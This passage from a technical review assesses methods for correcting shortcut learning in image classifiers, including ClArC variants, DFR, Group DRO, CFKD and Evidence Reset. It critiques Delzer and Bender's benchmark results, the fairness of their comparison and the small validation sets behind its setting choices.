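Anyone who has made the pairs can also run both images through the whole network and subtract the scores, f(x̃) − f(x). This measures the size of the effect over the whole distance that the activations move, instead of over a small step. But it also includes the effect of whatever the inserted shortcut hides, such as the skin under a band-aid.

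### Presence in the activations and reliance by the head

A probe on the activations shows whether they contain the shortcut, but not whether the head uses it. RR-ClArC changes only the head, so the probe gives the same result before and after the correction.

*Representation Is Not Reliance* (Gröbner, Arnold and Clement, 2026) examines the distinction between representing a shortcut and relying on it in vision models. It uses automated concept discovery to find visual patterns that might carry the shortcut in a model trained with one. These patterns predicted the label on biased data, but much less well when the correlation changed. The paper then looks for the same patterns, defined by the same example images, in a model trained without the bias. The patterns were still separable in that model, and they aligned with the label again when the test data contained the original correlation.

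A network can represent a shortcut clearly even if training did not reward relying on it. Whether the pattern predicts the label depends largely on the data. Testing whether the model relies on the pattern requires changing it and observing the output. When the paper's experiments weakened the shortcut patterns, the model's reliance on them changed. The patterns remained traceable through most layers and weakened only in the final stage, where the network pools across image positions.

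### Removing a cue from its original position

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, test reliance by replacing part of the activations. According to their title, image classifiers keep using visual cues after the cues are removed, but the removal is more limited than this suggests.

They used two datasets. In Waterbirds the cue was the background, and in UrbanCars, a collection of composite pictures of cars, it was either the background or an object that often appears with a certain type of car. For each image, they made a matching one without the cue and ran both through the same frozen network, either a ResNet-50 or a vision transformer. At one layer, they took the activations at the cue's positions in the original image and replaced them with those from the matching image. The rest of the network then finished the computation. They repeated this separately for each layer, and measured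 how much of the cue's effect the replacement undid:

W = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score without the cue).

For example, if a lake raises the score for "waterbird" from 3 to 5 and the replacement brings it down to 3.4, W is 0.8. If the replacement only brings it down to 4.8, W is 0.1.

The replacement undid most of the effect in early layers but stopped working in later ones. Wang and Lu call the effect locked in from the point where W stays at or below 0.2 for three consecutive tested layers. This happened in 86% to 93% of cases, and the median starting point was 57% to 66% of the way through the network, depending on the network and dataset. In most cases, the cue's influence on the activations had started to spread beyond its original position before W fell.

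The cue was still in the input image during these tests, so the early layers could pass information about it to other positions. In the vision transformer, the design also partly explains why the cue's effect became hard to undo. Such a network usually computes its answer from a separate class token, which Wang and Lu never replace, so replacing image positions after the last block can't change the answer. The more informative findings are that the effect often became hard to undo well before the end of the network, and that the same thing happened in ResNet-50, which averages over all positions.

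These results are a good argument against correcting only the positions where the shortcut is visible. They do not show that projection fails in late layers, because P-ClArC edits every position and can therefore also remove a cue that has spread, as long as it still lies along h.

Wang and Lu also propose a correction, Evidence Reset, which chooses a layer for each image and reconstructs what the activations at the cue's positions would have been without the cue. The method needs a mask of the cue for every new image. Averaged over the two networks, it raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 93.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 77.3% on UrbanCars. Using the best single layer for all images gave 91.4% and 73.9%, so most of the gain didn't depend on choosing a layer for each image.

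They also report the distance between the corrected predictions and the predictions without the cue, as a fraction of the distance before correction. An uncorrected network should therefore score exactly 1, but they list 0.89 and 0.92. Those figures need an explanation before anyone uses them to compare methods.

### The design of the main comparison

Delzer and Bender compared P-ClArC and RR-ClArC with three other corrections on the same networks. They wanted to imitate medical settings, where data are scarce and a shortcut may be almost perfectly correlated with the diagnosis. They used five datasets:

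| Dataset | Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer metastases? | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle at the earliest stage or growing? | Size of the follicle |

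For the first four datasets, Delzer and Bender constructed the two versions described earlier. The symmetric version has two rare groups, because the shortcut appears in 98% of one class and 2% of the other. The asymmetric version has one rare group, because the shortcut appears in half of one class and 2% of the other. Each version has 800 training images and 200 validation images, so a rare group has eight images for training and two for validation. The test sets are much larger. Follicles has 1,507 images, and they left its natural correlation unchanged.

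They trained one ResNet-18 from scratch on each of the nine training sets and then applied every correction to it. The three methods besides ClArC work as follows:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), as in the sparse autoencoder tests, retrains only the last layer on a balanced set of images. It assumes that the earlier layers already compute the legitimate features and that the last layer gives the shortcut too much weight.
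- Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) trains the whole network with more weight on the groups that have had the highest loss. Strong regularisation discourages the network from simply memorising the few images in the rare groups.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits each image just enough to change the network's prediction, and a teacher, such as a human expert, judges whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training data with its original label, which helps to fill the rare groups.

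For P-ClArC, Delzer and Bender also retrained the layers after the projection, which usually took one or two minutes. P-ClArC needed at most 25 passes through the data, while RR-ClArC sometimes needed more than 200.

### Results with true shortcut labels

The table shows average group accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent. Every method except CFKD used the true shortcut labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
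|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
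| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
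| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

Delzer and Bender conclude that CFKD was the most consistent method and that the explanation-based methods (CFKD and the two ClArC methods) generally did better than DFR and Group DRO. The first conclusion fits the table, where CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine cases and the second highest in two.

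The second conclusion is much stronger for RR-ClArC than for P-ClArC. RR-ClArC had a higher average group accuracy than both DFR and Group DRO in seven of the nine cases, and a higher worst-group accuracy than both in six. P-ClArC did so in five and three cases, respectively. Its advantage over Group DRO also comes mostly from Squares, the only synthetic dataset. In the other seven cases, the difference averages just 1.4 points.

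P-ClArC raised average group accuracy in every case, as did Group DRO. RR-ClArC raised it more than P-ClArC where it worked, but didn't improve it on asymmetric Camelyon17, where DFR, Group DRO and P-ClArC each added about six points. CFKD also failed there. Delzer and Bender inspected its edited images and couldn't find the reason, partly because it takes an expert to judge whether an edited picture of tissue still shows cancer.

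On Blond, CFKD is described as the only method that achieved a significant improvement. This is true of average group accuracy, but RR-ClArC raised worst-group accuracy from 38.2% to 55.8% in the symmetric version and from 40.6% to 66.1% in the asymmetric one. Its average hardly changed because other groups lost accuracy.

### How fair the comparison is

The study is not fully independent of the people who developed the methods. Sidney Bender is also the first author of the paper that introduced CFKD, and Christopher Anders, a co-author of that paper, helped develop both P-ClArC and RR-ClArC. The set-up also gave CFKD an important advantage by using a network trained on balanced data as its teacher, in place of a human expert. CFKD made four edited images for each training and validation image, so on a constructed dataset a human teacher would have to judge 4,000 images, while the other methods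 needed only 1,000 shortcut labels. CFKD may well be worth that effort, but calling it a method without shortcut labels understates how much feedback it needs.

The recommended way to use DFR is to retrain the last layer on images that the network has not seen. Delzer and Bender used a subset of the training images so that every method would have the same data. For the constructed datasets this left 32 images, and in most cases the network already classified all of them correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer barely changed. On Follicles, DFR had 372 images, of which the network initially classified 81.6% correctly, and it came second only to CFKD.

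DFR can do much better under other conditions. In Wang and Lu's tests, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 75.8% to 89.8%, close to Group DRO's 91.0%. The weak results in the table are therefore evidence about DFR only when it uses very few images that the network has already memorised.

Group DRO was also at some disadvantage because it normally trains a network from scratch, but here it was used to correct one that already fitted its training data. Only one network was tested per dataset, so the results don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

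### Results with labels from SpRAy

Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with shortcut labels from SpRAy, which groups images by their heatmaps. Automatic grouping almost never gave usable labels, so they drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional maps. Even then, the labels were good enough in only five of the nine cases. The table again shows average and worst-group accuracy. CFKD does not use the labels, so its scores are the same as before.

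| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 5.0 | 64.2 / 49.0 | 76.1 / 39.7 | 86.8 / 75.2 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 68.8 / 45.2 | 76.8 / 56.0 | 76.2 / 32.2 | 90.4 / 73.8 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 54.0 / 18.8 | 59.6 / 40.8 | 64.6 / 34.6 | 57.0 / 12.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
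| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 77.5 / 57.5 | 77.0 / 38.6 | 76.5 / 32.2 | 75.8 / 34.7 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 76.1 / 66.7 | 73.5 / 59.3 | 78.3 / 66.7 | 68.8 / 45.8 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

RR-ClArC now did better than both DFR and Group DRO only on Squares, where the SpRAy labels were almost perfect. On Follicles it made the network worse. P-ClArC still raised average group accuracy in all five cases, although on Camelyon17 it lowered worst-group accuracy by about ten points.

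The labels for the rare groups, which matter most, were often poor, though not in every dataset. In symmetric Smiling, only 6 of the 30 faces that SpRAy put in the group for non-smiling people with an opaque watermark belonged there. SpRAy also found patterns other than the intended shortcut. It separated images with a black bar across them in Camelyon17 and grouped people by background colour in Blond. These may have been real shortcuts, since both could correlate with the label by chance in such small samples, but they did not help to label the intended one.

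### Choosing settings with two validation images

RR-ClArC's accuracy depends heavily on its settings, such as the layer and the strength of the penalty. Delzer and Bender chose the settings with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. In the constructed datasets, each rare group had only two such images, so the group's accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Getting one more of these images right raised the average over the four groups by 12.5 points, more than most of the differences between methods in the tables.

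Trying many settings makes this worse. For P-ClArC, the choices included 13 layers, two classes from which to compute the CAV, two kinds of CAV and three ways of pooling, which gives up to 156 combinations. A symmetric dataset has four rare validation images. If every combination classified such images correctly only half of the time, and the results were independent, about ten combinations would still get all four right by luck. But a correction that is right 90% of the time would miss at least one of the four in about a third of such validation sets. Real combinations share a network and make similar mistakes, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

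The results show the same problem. On asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC worked best after the first layer on the validation images, but after the sixth on the test images. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC scored 79.6% with true labels and 86.8% with the slightly worse SpRAy labels. Better labels should have scored higher, so this seven-point difference gives a fair indication of how much luck affected the results, and many of the gaps between methods are smaller than that.

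Wrong labels can also lead to a poor choice of settings, even when the estimated direction is good enough. Of the 20 RR-ClArC settings with the best validation scores on symmetric Smiling, the twelfth would have done about as well on the test images as the correction with true labels, but the first reached only 57.0%.

More validation images would help but may not be enough. Follicles had larger rare groups, and with true labels, the setting with the best validation score among the top 20 also did best on the test images. With SpRAy labels, choosing a setting by validation score was no better than choosing at random. Even with true labels, P-ClArC scored 76.6% on Follicles with the SVM direction selected by validation, but would have scored 81.1% with a pattern CAV and the same other settings. DFR and Group DRO have far fewer settings to choose from, so their results probably depended less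 on luck.
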